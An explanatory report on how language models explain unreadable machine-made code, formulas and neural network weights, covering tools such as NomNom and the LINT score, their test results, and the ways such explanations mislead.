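# Using language models to explain machine-made code and networks that people cannot read

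## What makes a machine-made artifact unreadable, and what an explanation must do

Computers produce a lot of code and mathematics that no person wrote and few people can follow. Some of it comes from programs that search for other programs, some from simulated evolution, some from compilers, and a large part from training neural networks. The results usually work, but anyone who wants to trust, repair or learn from them needs to know what they do. The easy way to find out is now to ask a large language model, a system such as ChatGPT or Claude that learned to write text and code from large amounts of both.

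In this report, the artifact is the thing that needs explaining, whether it is a program, a formula or the numbers inside a neural network, and the explainer is the language model that reads and describes it. Artifacts are hard to read for very different reasons, and how far anyone can rely on the explainer depends partly on the reason.

### The kinds of artifact

A program synthesizer searches for a program that satisfies a specification, often just a list of inputs and the outputs they should produce. DreamCoder (2020) is a synthesizer that also builds a library of reusable functions as it solves more tasks. From examples such as [9, 2, 7, 1] becoming [1, 2, 7, 9], it found a program that sorts lists. *Generative Explanations for Program Synthesizers* (Nazari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) translates that program into Python, where a typical line is `return g2(list(filter(g12, x1)))`.

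The program does sort the list. To find the third smallest number, it keeps every number that has fewer than three smaller ones in the list (2, 7 and 1) and takes the largest of those (7). It does the same for every other position. A human programmer would type `sorted(x)`. The program's code is unidiomatic, meaning that it is correct but written in a way no programmer would choose. Names like g1 and x11 make it even harder to read. Nazari and colleagues cite an estimate that identifiers (the names of functions, variables and so on) make up 70% of ordinary source code, so losing meaningful names is a serious problem. They left eight of DreamCoder's programs out of their test set because they could not explain them either.

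Genetic programming breeds its programs or formulas. It starts from a population of random candidates, scores them, and makes each new generation by altering and recombining the ones that score well. Maddigan, Lensen and Xue (2024), in *Explaining Genetic Programming Trees using Large Language Models*, used it to boil 13 chemical measurements of Italian wines down to two numbers per wine. One of the two resulting formulas is:

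```
sig(ReLU(proline − colour)) × ReLU(|−0.5951 − colour| + max(−0.8216, alcohol))
```

Here ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and sig squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The formula fits on one line and its inputs have names, but there is no design reason for its shape. Nobody chose −0.5951; the number survived because formulas containing it scored well. When Maddigan and colleagues ran the same method on images of 1,024 pixels, the formulas were also hard to read because they were much larger and their inputs were labeled only f0 to f1023.

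A newer variant gives the breeding step to a language model. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) describes how FunSearch, published in *Nature* in December 2023, feeds selected heuristics back to the model as plain code so that it can write new ones. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for a problem too hard to solve exactly, such as packing items into bins as they arrive. One FunSearch heuristic contains the line `elif (bin - item) <= 12: return 0.95`, which gives a bin a priority of 0.95 if the item would leave 10 to 12 units free. Any programmer can read that line, but Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out that it never affects a decision, because an empty bin is always available and scores 0.99. Only by running another heuristic did they discover that its behaviour depends on a threshold of about 20 units of spare room, a number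 that appears nowhere in the code.

Obfuscation is rewriting a program so that it is harder to read but behaves the same. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, took examples from a contest for unreadable C code. One example, which includes `if(--Q){main(Q,O);O[Q][0]^=0X80;`, prints all the proper subsets of a list of words. It flips a bit in the first letter of a word to record whether that word belongs to the current subset, and a reader who misses this is unlikely to understand the rest. Bashir and colleagues also obfuscated game-playing programs more crudely, by adding up to 71 lines that have no effect.

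Compilers have a similar effect as a by-product of translating source code into machine instructions, which discards the comments, most of the names and much of the structure. A compiler can turn a multiplication by five into `lea eax, [rdi+rdi*4]`, which uses an instruction meant for calculating memory addresses. Decompilation, which turns machine code back into something like source code, can recover the arithmetic but not the original names, so any new names are guesses.

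A trained neural network normally has no original symbolic program to recover. Its weights are the learned numbers that determine what it computes, and Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* gives typical examples, such as -0.180, -0.080 and 0.191. Even a small image classifier can have about 125,000 of them. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), an ordinary trained controller uses every weight, and no one can explain why any single weight has its value.

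Some networks are an exception. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) examined networks whose weights GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had written directly, without training. In its network for the video game Breakout, only 815 of 20,486 weights are non-zero and the units behave like on/off switches, so the network is effectively a program stored as weights. A network that learns the game by trial and error ends up with nearly all its weights non-zero, with a median size of 0.08. A claim that a model "can read neural networks" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind it read.

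### A function that counts

Most of the difficulties already show up in a function of two lines. Nazari and colleagues use one of this kind (the list has the name `xs`):

```
def g(xs):
    return reduce(lambda x, y: x + 1, xs, 0)
```

`reduce` is Python's version of a fold. It goes through a list and, at each element, computes a new running value from the old one and the element. In `g`, the running value starts at 0 and each update computes `x + 1`, where `x` is the old value. On [9, 2, 7], the running value goes 0, 1, 2, 3. `reduce` passes in each element as `y`, but `g` doesn't use it. The result is the length of the list, although nothing in the code mentions length or counting.

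A reader could easily mistake `g` for a function that adds up the list, since it contains a fold and a plus sign. Testing it on [9, 2, 7] would reveal the error, because the sum is 18 and `g` returns something else. On [1, 1, 1] both readings give 3, so a person who tried only that list would not notice the mistake.

An explainer can describe `g` at several levels, and it can make the same mistake at each of them.

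| Level of explanation | Correct for `g` | The adding-up mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A name | `length` | `total` |
| A summary of purpose | Returns how many elements the list has | Returns the sum of the numbers in the list |
| A step-by-step account | Starts at 0, adds 1 for each element whatever its value, returns the result | Starts at 0, adds each element in turn, returns the result |
| An equivalent readable program | `len(xs)` | `sum(xs)` |

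A name is the quickest of these to read and the easiest to test, and NomNom, the naming system of Nazari and colleagues, takes advantage of this. But a name also leaves the most out. A step-by-step account lets a reader follow a particular run, but it gets long quickly. An equivalent program is the most demanding level, since a machine can run it next to the original and compare. Goworek and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each turn the Breakout network into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Equivalence alone is not enough, because a program can be equivalent to a plain one and still be hard to read, as the obfuscated subset program is.

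A function's purpose also depends on the code around it. Nazari and colleagues place `g` inside a larger function that returns `xs[g(xs) - 1]`, the last element of the list. There, `g` is used to find the final position, and any other way of computing the length would work as well.

### How explanations go wrong

Some explanations are false. DreamCoder's sorting program has a helper function that finds the n-th smallest number. When Nazari and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, to name this function, it proposed `findNearestNumber`. The same plain prompting produced no appropriate names for the 12 functions in their study with student programmers; the researchers judged four names nonsensical and eight misleading. The misleading names are probably more dangerous, because a nonsensical name is easier to recognize as wrong.

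An explanation can also be incomplete. GPT-3.5 suggested the name `transformList` for a function that returns the first n elements of a list. Nazari and colleagues call this name misleading, though one might equally call it uninformative, since it would fit a large share of functions that take a list. More recently, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games they had designed. Astra correctly recovered from the weights where things are on the board, but this would not help anyone play, because Astra mostly missed how the games work, such as which action does what.

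An explanation can also fail by paraphrasing the code line by line without stating its purpose. For the bin-packing heuristic, such a paraphrase would accurately list eleven conditions and their scores. A reader would still not learn that the heuristic places an item where it leaves at most 7 units free in the bin, or otherwise more than 21, and never an amount in between. Bashir and colleagues told their explainer, GPT-4, to avoid line-by-line accounts and programming jargon, because otherwise it could describe even a neural network by listing the layers and weights, which would be accurate but explain nothing. GPT-4 still sometimes used phrases like "after a nested for-loop", so they added another model to catch them.

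Invented purposes are harder to spot. A user of Maddigan and colleagues' system asked its chatbot, which ran on GPT-3.5, to explain the wine formula further. The chatbot replied that proline is an amino acid that contributes to flavour, that colour intensity reflects the concentration of pigments, and that alcohol affects taste and aroma. It named the right three variables but didn't explain what the formula does with them, which is not hard to work out. Maddigan and colleagues rescale every measurement, and if the range is 0 to 1 (the default of the tool they used), the `max` always picks alcohol and the second ReLU has no effect. The formula then reduces to the sum of colour, alcohol and 0.5951, multiplied by a factor that rises from 0.5 to at most 0.73 as proline exceeds colour. The chatbot had been prompted to say why features matter "in the context of the dataset", which may partly explain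 its answer.

The same paper gives a clearer example. When asked about GP-MaL, the scoring method behind the formula, the ordinary ChatGPT website wrongly expanded the name to "Generative Pretrained Transformer for Malicious Software" and based the rest of its answer on that.

Newer models do this too, at least with weights. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the complete weights of small image classifiers as plain text. One of these networks sorted satellite images into six kinds of land cover with 99.57% accuracy, but Opus 5.5 described it as a classifier of animal photos. It labeled one output "frog" because of a feature that responds most to trees. Its local arithmetic was often good, though, and it correctly inferred that another network had received only about three training updates. A reader who checks the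 arithmetic and finds it right is then inclined to trust the mistaken interpretation as well. Ahmed tested one model and mostly ran each condition once, so the experiment is better evidence that these errors happen than of how often they happen.

### Three questions to ask of an explanation

An explanation must be true of the artifact, cover all the behaviour that matters, and be usable by a person. It can do well on one of these requirements and badly on the others, though they are easy to confuse.

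The other helper function in DreamCoder's sorting program, `g2`, returns the largest number in a list. The name `findLargestElement` is accurate, but it doesn't indicate that `g2` crashes on an empty list. This omission is harmless inside the sorting program, where `g2` never receives an empty list. But a programmer who copies `g2` into another program might pass it an empty list and cause a crash. Nobody can tell from the explanation alone which behaviour matters, because that depends on what the reader intends to do.

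Whether an explanation is useful also depends on the reader. Maddigan and colleagues distinguish developers, subject experts and lay users, who need quite different vocabularies. Bashir and colleagues worry that a language model may know more about strategy games than the beginners it explains them to, so beginners might not understand an explanation that another model can follow. Herrmann and Pallez use a stricter test, in which a method is interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". Under this test, code can be readable without being interpretable.

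An explanation can be easy to read and still be wrong, incomplete, or no help in predicting what the artifact will do. When a person writes a clear and confident account of a program, that is some evidence that they understood it, because such an account is difficult to write otherwise. Language models can write one whether or not they have understood the program. Their prose is about as smooth when they have misread the artifact, and a summary can leave out half the artifact's behaviour without the omission showing in the text.

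Readers do not reliably correct for misleading names. In the study by Nazari and colleagues, some students noticed that a name did not match the code but trusted the name anyway. Others ignored the names and tried to work out the function by hand. None of them discovered what the functions really did, except in one of the four tasks.

The model's stated confidence is not much help either. Goworek and colleagues scrambled the weights of game-playing networks, so that they no longer encoded any game, and gave them to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It answered "Pac-Man" seven times out of eight, with a median confidence of 80%.

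## Naming the parts of a synthesized program and testing the names

A model's explanation can be fluent and confident but wrong, so it needs a test that does not rely on the model's own output. Nazari and colleagues devised an easy test for function names. They give the proposed name to a model that has not seen the function, ask it to write a function with that name, and run the result in place of the original. If the whole program still works, the name is probably right.

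Their system, NomNom, ran on GPT-3.5, so its scores are out of date. But the procedure would work with any model, and they measured the benefits and drawbacks of each step.

### How GPT-3.5 named the sorting program

DreamCoder's sorting program has a main function, `f`, and two helpers, `g1` and `g2`. Nazari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *NomNom*, a conference poster, compress it to three definitions. In Python they look like this:

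```
def f(l):
    return [g1(l, n + 1) for n in range(len(l))]

def g1(l, n):
    return g2([z for z in l if n > len([u for u in l if z > u])])

def g2(l):
    return [y for y in l if len([z for z in l if z > y]) == 0][0]
```

`g2` finds the largest number in a list by looking for one that no other number exceeds. `g1` uses it to find the n-th smallest number, as described earlier, and `f` calls `g1` for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. On [9, 2, 7, 1], `g2` receives [1], [2, 1], [2, 7, 1] and [9, 2, 7, 1] in turn and returns 1, 2, 7 and 9, which is the sorted list.

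GPT-3.5 received a longer version, in which `g1` contains three functions nested inside one another. It was given the code and the types (the kinds of value that go in and come out), but no examples. It named the main function `largestSmallestIndices`, `g1` `findNearestNumber`, as mentioned earlier, and `g2` `getFirstItemMinThanArgumentValue`. Parts of these names match parts of the code. For example, `g2` does take a first item after some comparisons. The model seems to have named the operations in the code without working out what they do together.

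Nazari and colleagues then rewrote the helpers the way a programmer would, with `sorted(l)[n]` for `g1` and `max(l)` for `g2`. GPT-3.5 then suggested `get_nth_sorted_element` and `calculateMax`. It also named the main function, `f`, correctly (`get_sorted_values`), although the code of `f` had not changed. The model could therefore recognize a sorting function when the code was written in a familiar way. Code2Vec, an older tool built for naming functions, had similar trouble with DreamCoder's programs and often returned the placeholder name. Rewriting doesn't solve the problem in general, because only someone who already knows what a function does can safely rewrite it.

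### Recording what each function did

A synthesized program comes with examples that it satisfies. Anyone can run it on those examples and log what each function inside it receives and returns. For `g2`, the log is:

```
g2([1]) = 1
g2([2, 1]) = 2
g2([2, 7, 1]) = 7
g2([9, 2, 7, 1]) = 9
```

A log of one function's inputs and outputs inside a larger program is a subspecification. The term comes from *Explainable Program Synthesis by Localizing Specifications* (Nazari, Huang and colleagues, 2023), where it meant a logical formula giving the exact conditions that a replacement for part of a program must meet. A log is easier for beginners to read but stricter than necessary. Any replacement that reproduces the log keeps the whole program correct on its examples, but so would some replacements that don't match it.

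Logging is harder for a function like DreamCoder's original `g1`, which takes a list and returns another function that takes n. A simple log would record only that `g1` returned "a function". NomNom's interpreter therefore records a call only once all the inputs have been supplied and the result is an ordinary value, as in `g1([9, 2, 7, 1])(3) = 7`.

NomNom puts the log into the prompt next to the code and asks for a meaningful name. GPT-3.5 then gave correct names to `g2` (`findLargestElement`) and `f` (`sortList`). Its new name for `g1`, `genNextGreaterValue`, was still wrong, even though the answer is almost explicit in the log. Across all test programs, adding the log raised the share of correct names from 24% to 60%, a larger gain than from any later step.

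### Testing a name by rebuilding the function

The rebuilder is a second model that writes a new program from the explanation alone. In NomNom, the explanation is the function's name, and the rebuilder also gets the function's type. Both models were GPT-3.5, but the rebuilding request did not include the original code. For `findLargestElement`, the rebuilder wrote a loop that tracks the largest number so far, starting from 0, and returns it, which is equivalent to `max([0] + x)` in Python.

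NomNom substitutes this function for `g2` and runs the sorting program on its examples again. The program still sorts them correctly, so NomNom keeps the name.

For `genNextGreaterValue`, the rebuilder wrote a function that returns the smallest list element greater than a given number. When this function replaces `g1`, the program turns [9, 2, 7, 1] into [2, 7, 7, 7]. Only the third element is correct, and only by coincidence, so NomNom discards the name.

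After a failure, NomNom prompts a language model for a new name, up to 20 times. Retrying can help because language models often give different answers to the same prompt.

The last improvement is to name the functions from the bottom up. One of DreamCoder's programs checks whether a list contains the number 5. Its main function calls a helper, which calls another function to count how often a value occurs and then tests whether the count is above zero. GPT-3.5 struggled to name the main function while the helpers had names like `a3`. Once the counting function is named `countOccurrences`, it is much easier to see that the helper tests whether a value is present and that the main function looks for a 5. A wrong name for a low-level function could also mislead the model, which is a reason to test each name before using it in the next prompt.

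### What a passed test proves

The rebuilt `findLargestElement` wrongly starts its maximum at 0, so it returns 0 for [-3, -1], while the original `g2` returns -1. It also returns 0 for an empty list, while `g2` crashes. It still passes the test because the logged lists are never empty and contain only positive numbers.

So passing proves only that the program still gives the right outputs on its examples, not that the rebuilt function is equivalent to the original. That is indirect evidence for the name, since a model given only the name and the type wrote a function the program could use. Here the name is right, although the rebuilt code is faulty. But a wrong name for `g2`, `findLargestPositiveNumber`, would almost certainly pass too.

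Nazari and colleagues warn that showing readers the rebuilt function as a cleaner version of the original would give up the synthesizer's guarantees. In this case, even a rebuilt function that passed the test would make the sorting program return wrong results, such as turning [-3, -1] into [0, 0].

NomNom tests whether the whole program still works, so a name can pass even if it describes a quite different function. The last-element program from earlier computes `xs[g(xs) - 1]`, where `g` returns the length of the list. A function that always returns 0 would also work, because Python treats `xs[-1]` as the last element. If the examples contain no negative numbers, `countNegativeNumbers` would return 0 on all of them and pass as a name for `g`.

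Sometimes the test checks nothing because the function being named never runs. DreamCoder's program for reversing a list has a helper that computes (x + 1) mod 3, the remainder after dividing x + 1 by 3. The program applies this helper only to the elements of an empty list, so any rebuilt function of the right type would pass. One of the names that passed was `modulo_plus_one`, which sounds more like taking the remainder first and then adding one. For x = 2, that gives 3 instead of 0. NomNom's final name, `addOneModThree`, is correct, but the test provides no evidence of that. Users of this method should check how often each function ran before relying on a pass.

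An incomplete name can also pass the test if the rebuilder guesses what is missing. Smith, Fowler and colleagues (2025), in *ReDefining Code Comprehension*, used much the same test to grade exam answers. They showed 366 programming students a short function, asked for a name, and had GPT-4o write code from it. One function counts the strings in a list that have a given length. The answer `count_strings` leaves out the length, but it could still pass because GPT-4o was also given the types of the function's inputs, a list of strings and a whole number. Comparing the number to the strings' lengths is an obvious guess, since it has few other likely uses.

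Smith and colleagues then required five rebuilt functions, instead of one, to pass every test. This rejected `count_strings` and very few good names, but it still let through `count_same_length`, which does not make clear what has to be the same as what. NomNom's rebuilder is also given the function's type, and a function from a list of numbers to a single number is quite likely to be a sum, a length, a maximum or a minimum. A useful control would be to give the rebuilder the type and a meaningless name. If its functions often pass, then passing with the real name is little evidence that the name is good.

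### More correct names, or fewer wrong ones

Nazari and colleagues started with 155 list-processing tasks that DreamCoder had solved. They dropped the programs they could not explain and three more that did not do what the user wanted, which left 144 programs with 344 functions. They wrote a reference name for each function by hand and had a visiting student check the names.

A program then scored each proposed name by its Jaro similarity to the reference name and counted any score above 0.7 as correct. Jaro similarity measures, from 0 to 1, how much two strings share the same letters in roughly the same order. Because it compares spelling rather than meaning, it can reject correct names and accept wrong ones. The program rejected `countElementsMatchingValue` because the reference was `countOccurrencesOfK`, although the two mean the same thing. `findSmallestElement` has a similarity of about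 0.82 to `findLargestElement`, so a name with the opposite meaning could count as correct. The accuracy figures are probably more useful for comparing versions of the system than as absolute numbers.

The table gives the results, with the last column calculated from the two before it.

| Version | Correct, of names given | Functions that got a name | Functions with a correct name | Functions with a wrong name |
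|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and type only | 24% | 82% | 20% | 62% |
| With subspecifications | 60% | 97% | 58% | 39% |
| With the rebuild test | 82% | 42% | 34% | 8% |
| Asking again after a failure | 79% | 72% | 57% | 15% |
| Also naming from the bottom up | 79% | 76% | 59% | 17% |

(The paper gives both 72% and 76% as the recovered response rate. The lower figure is for asking again and the higher one for the complete system.)

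The complete system names 59% of functions correctly, about the same as the 58% for the version with subspecifications but no test. However, it gives wrong names to only 17% of functions, compared with 39% without the test. The correct names therefore come from the logs, while the test and retries mostly remove wrong ones. As a result, about a quarter of the functions keep their placeholder names. A placeholder is usually better than a wrong name, because a reader who sees `g1` at least knows that nobody has explained the function.

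When the test is used only once, it rejects many correct names. Nazari, Swayamdipta and colleagues break down one run in a revised version of the study, *Generating Function Names to Improve Comprehension of Synthesized Programs*. GPT-3.5 produced 200 correct names, and another 144 were missing or wrong. The test rejected 119 of the 144, but it also rejected 78 of the correct names. About 40% of its rejections were therefore mistakes, so a failed test is much weaker evidence against a name than a passed test is for it.

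A correct name can fail because the rebuilder's code does not run, has the wrong type or settles some detail differently. For example, the rewritten body for `g1`, `sorted(l)[n]`, counts positions from 0, while the original counts from 1. Inside the sorting program, the rewritten version would return 2 where it should return 1, and it would crash at the last position. The name `get_nth_sorted_element` fits both versions, but NomNom would discard it if the rebuilder also counted from 0.

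Asking again recovers many of these losses, but it also gives wrong names more chances to pass. Suppose GPT-3.5 never finds the right name for some function, and each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a wrong name that passes. Over 20 attempts, the chance that at least one wrong name passes is 88%. In practice, accuracy fell only from 82% to 79%. Still, one pass in 20 attempts is a much looser standard than the five out of five that Smith and colleagues required. One could allow many new names but accept a name only after several independent rebuilds pass.

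The retries also show that some functions failed for reasons other than chance. In the run above, about 43% of functions passed on the first attempt, and more than a quarter still had no name after 20. If every function had the same chance on every attempt, practically all of them would have had a name by then. For some functions, either GPT-3.5 kept proposing unsuitable names or the rebuilder could not write the function from a good one. More attempts would probably not have helped much with these functions.

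The extra computing is modest. Generating a name takes one request without the test and two with it. The complete system needed a median of four requests. Nazari and colleagues put the time at 5 to 10 seconds per function.

### What students made of the names

Nazari and colleagues recruited 36 engineering students from seven American and Canadian universities and split them into two groups of 18. All the students knew Python and could write a program that adds up a list.

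The first group explained four DreamCoder programs, which sort a list, reverse a list, check for a 5, and return the second and third elements. Each student saw two programs with names GPT-3.5 had given from the code and types alone, and two with NomNom's names. For the sorting program, the GPT-3.5 names were `findMaxElementIndex`, `getHighestValueInList` and `getLowestUnusedValue`, and the NomNom names were `sortList`, `getOrderedElement` and `getLargestElement`. These came from a different run than the names above. The students said what each function does and then walked through the program on a particular input.

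The students' average comprehension score was 18% with the plain GPT-3.5 names and 76% with NomNom's. The revised version of the study gives 23% and 81%, which is about the same gain. The study had only 18 students and four programs, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less clear what the gap measures. A student can answer that `sortList` sorts a list without reading its code. The walk-through is a better test of understanding, and the students did much better on it with good names too. But when they could not follow the code, some of them guessed from the names how the functions work together. The study also compared good names with bad ones, most of them misleading, rather than with neutral ones like `g1`, so part of the improvement may come from removing harmful names. A third condition with placeholder names would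 have separated the benefit of good names from the harm of bad ones.

Even with good names, students needed effort to confirm what they thought the code did, and they complained that it did simple things in complicated ways. A student who could not explain a helper function often could not explain the function that called it, or the one above that. This suggests that a wrong name does more harm on a low-level function than on one near the top.

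The second group rated names from several versions of the system on a five-point scale from "inappropriate" to "appropriate". They gave the top rating to NomNom's names in 76% of responses and to the plain GPT-3.5 names in 2%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average ratings were 0.89 and 0.11.

These students could see the subspecifications, and most of them checked whether the name fitted the logged examples, which NomNom's own test also uses. They would probably have approved a name that fits the log but is wrong elsewhere, too. Their ratings are more useful as a check on the spelling measure. Of the 40 names they rated, only three counted as correct by that measure but got an average rating of "neutral" or lower.

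### Newer models and other kinds of program

The revised version includes a rerun with a January 2024 release of GPT-4. The plain prompt produced a name for every function, and 38% of the names were correct. The complete system named 81% of the functions, with an accuracy of 77%. The better model narrowed the gap by improving the plain prompt's results, while NomNom's accuracy hardly changed. That may be partly because good names that use different words score low on the spelling measure, which would limit how high any model can score.

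GPT-4 is now old, and Nazari's publication list from 2025 includes no later rerun. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have translated a game-playing network into working Python, so they would very likely name helpers like `g1` and `g2` correctly from the code alone, but that is a guess until someone tests it. Newly synthesized programs would be a fairer test than the original ones, because the sorting program and its explanation have been online for years and newer models may have learned them.

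The same problem exists in logic programming, where a program consists of facts and rules about relations such as "X is a parent of Y". Systems that learn such programs from data sometimes invent a new, unnamed relation to simplify the rules. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) proposes having language models name these relations, because unnamed ones make a long list of rules hard to understand and debug. In principle, NomNom's test could be used here too. A second model would write rules for the relation from its proposed name, and the name would pass if the learned program reached the same conclusions with those rules as with the original ones.

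## Scoring an explanation by rebuilding the program from it

NomNom tests one name at a time, but you can also test a whole explanation by rebuilding the program from it and comparing its behavior with the original's. Bashir and colleagues based the LINT score (LLM-based INTerpretability) on this check. It runs from 0 to 1 and is meant to measure how readable a program is. They used GPT-4 for every step. A low score can mean that the program is hard to read, but it can also come from a poor explainer or a poor rebuilder, and the score doesn't show which of the three caused it.

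### How the score works

The explainer receives the program, a description of the programming language, and the constraints against jargon and line-by-line accounts. A separate instance of GPT-4, the verifier, compares the explanation with the program and checks whether the explanation contains jargon or step-by-step instructions. If it does, the explainer writes a new one. The rebuilder then writes five programs from the accepted explanation, without seeing the original, and only the best of the five counts.

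The score for a set of programs is the average over the set:

```
LINT(Π, B) = (1/n) × Σ B(π, R(E(π, G, C), G))
```

Π is the set of n programs, and π is one of them. E is the explainer and R is the rebuilder. Both get G, the description of the language, but only the explainer gets C, the list of constraints. B compares the behaviour of the original and rebuilt programs, and is 1 if they behave identically. With five attempts, the sum uses the highest of the five B values.

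Without the constraints, the explainer could give the rebuilder the code to copy. Every program would then score 1, but the score would measure only GPT-4's ability to copy.

The line between explanation and dictation is unclear, though, because some programs are hard to explain without their steps. The supplement to the paper includes two explanations of an obfuscated program that calculates the number 3.14. The verifier rejected the one that ends with the program's final calculation, which multiplies the negative of one number by 4 and divides by the square of another. It accepted the other, which compares the program to moving something from a full container to an empty one and ends with "you calculate a number and display it", although nobody could rebuild the program from that. If the explainer has understood only the steps, the ban on steps alone lowers its score.

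### Ten C programs

The first experiment used ten small tasks in C, such as sorting a string, calculating a factorial and playing tic-tac-toe. Each task had a plain program and an obfuscated one that had won a contest for unreadable code. B, the share of inputs for which the rebuilt program gave the right output, was 1.0 for all ten plain programs and 0.0 for all ten obfuscated ones.

That result is clear, but some of the individual scores look doubtful. One plain program is supposed to print digits of e, the number that starts 2.718, which is the sum of 1 divided by each factorial (1/1 + 1/1 + 1/2 + 1/6 and so on). As printed in the supplement, the program adds up the factorials themselves. If a user asks for 3 digits in base 10, it prints "1 0", because 1 + 1 + 2 + 6 = 10. GPT-4 nevertheless explained that the program displays the number that starts 2.71828, probably because the main function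 is named `computeE`. The rebuilder then wrote a program that does calculate e but refuses base 10, which the original accepts.

The score was 1.0 even though the explanation was false and the two programs behave differently. The most likely reason is that Bashir and colleagues compared the rebuilt program with what the original was meant to do rather than with what it did. Running both programs on the same inputs would have avoided this error.

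The opposite happened with the obfuscated program that was supposed to print the first 100 prime numbers. The printed code instead carries out the steps of SHA-512, a standard method for computing a file's fingerprint, and outputs eight long hexadecimal numbers. GPT-4 described a vault with 8 chambers and a set of 16 cards, a copy of the vault, 80 rounds of adjustments, and a final step that adds the copy's values back to the original. That is roughly how SHA-512 works. GPT-4's description leaves out how each adjustment is made, so a rebuild would have failed anyway, but even a correct explanation of this code could not have led to a list of primes.

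An explanation can also score 0.0 when it is nearly right. The obfuscated subset program described earlier marks and unmarks words by flipping a bit. GPT-4 got the order of the steps right, but wrote only that the program alters each phrase "in a special way". The rebuilder implemented this by putting an asterisk in front of the phrase. A second alteration removes the mark in the original program but adds another asterisk in the rebuilt one, so the rebuilt program can't list the subsets. An explanation that described a program for adding two numbers as a child sorting toys into groups also scored 0.0.

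### Twenty programs for a strategy game

The second experiment gives partial credit. It uses MicroRTS, a simple real-time strategy game in which two players collect resources, train units and fight. Bashir and colleagues took 20 programs from about 1,000 that a synthesizer had produced by playing against its own earlier programs. Each program loops through the player's units and gives them orders, such as `u.train(Heavy, EnemyDir, 8)`, which trains up to 8 Heavy units on the side facing the enemy. A unit keeps the first order it gets, so the arrangement of the loops determines which orders take priority.

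They compared each original with its rebuild in three ways: how often the two choose the same action in the same game state, how often the two get the same result against ten opponents, and how much the two differ in the units trained and resources collected. Then they added code that was supposed to have no effect and repeated the procedure. They did the same with ten programs that people had written in Java.

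| Programs | Lines added | Same action | Same result | Difference in units and resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesized | 0 | 0.945 | 0.840 | 0.133 |
| Synthesized | 10 | 0.866 | 0.705 | 0.272 |
| Synthesized | 23 | 0.732 | 0.490 | 0.418 |
| Written by people | 0 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Written by people | 38 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| Written by people | 71 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

Every measure gets worse as the amount of useless code grows. But some of the 23 lines may not be useless. One of them is in a loop over all the player's units and orders each to train Heavy units, which a Barracks can do. If any of the lines do have an effect, these are no longer quite the same programs in a less readable form.

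The explanations also avoid programming jargon but are still close to line-by-line accounts of the programs. For a program containing `u.train(Ranged,Left,50)`, `u.idle()` and `u.build(Barracks,Down,20)`, GPT-4 explained that the player trains 50 Ranged units towards the left, keeps them idle, and then builds up to 20 Barracks downwards. It explained the remaining orders in the same way. The loops also carried over into the rebuilt program, because Bashir and colleagues gave the explainer and the rebuilder the same rules for converting between nested loops and priorities. A line-by-line account may be fair for programs this simple, since there is little to explain beyond the orders. But it makes a high score weak evidence that GPT-4 understood why a strategy works.

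### How much agreement comes for free

The rebuilt program's action agreement of 0.732 is about what a random program from the same set would score. Bashir and colleagues compared each original with a random other program from the set, and the two chose the same action in 0.733 of cases. Programs in the set often agree, partly because so many actions in a match are workers collecting resources.

They print this baseline next to the scores but do not correct for it. The correction takes one line, and has the same form as the one statisticians use for agreement between human raters:

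```
corrected score = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)
```

For the unmodified programs, the corrected score is (0.945 − 0.733) / (1 − 0.733), or about 0.79. It falls to 0.50 with 10 added lines and to 0 with 23. The programs that GPT-4 rebuilt from the most obfuscated code resembled the originals no more than a random program from the pool did.

This does not mean that those explanations were worthless, because the rebuilder had never seen the pool. Bashir and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to write a good program for the same map without any explanation, and again kept the best of five. These programs got the same match results as the originals in 0.42 of cases, compared with 0.615 for random programs from the pool. Correcting the match results with each baseline gives quite different pictures:

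| Lines added | Same result | Corrected, random program from the pool | Corrected, GPT-4 without an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.840 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.705 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| 23 | 0.490 | −0.32 | 0.12 |

The last column better measures what an explanation contributes, since GPT-4 does the writing in both cases. The middle column better shows whether the rebuilt program captures anything that distinguishes the original from other synthesized programs, and its results are not encouraging.

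Even these corrected scores are probably too high when the baseline is a random program, because only one random program was drawn while the rebuilder got five attempts. Extra attempts raise the chance of succeeding by luck, as they did for NomNom's wrong names.

In the follow-up study *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis averaged the attempts instead. Action agreement was 0.721 for unmodified programs, 0.646 at the first level of obfuscation and 0.578 at the second. They drew a new sample of 20 programs, so these numbers are not strictly comparable with the old ones. But if random programs agree about as often in the new sample as in the old one, the average rebuild of an unmodified program was no closer to the original than a random program would have been. Agreement fell steadily with obfuscation, so LINT can still rank programs,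 but its absolute values mean little.

A rebuild score is hard to interpret without knowing what the same procedure scores with no explanation, what a typical program of the same kind scores, and how many attempts each got. The programs written by people have no such baseline, so it is impossible to say how impressive their score of 0.98 is.

### What the rebuilder already knows

The plain C program for prime numbers tests whether a number n is prime by dividing it by 2, 3, 4 and so on, and stops once the square of the divisor exceeds n. GPT-4's explanation describes numbers divisible only by 1 and themselves, and mentions that the program stops after a hundred of them, but leaves out where the divisions stop. The rebuilt program still stops dividing at exactly the same point, and its function is also called `isPrime`. The rebuilder didn't need a full explanation, because the program is a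 textbook exercise and it could write the standard solution.

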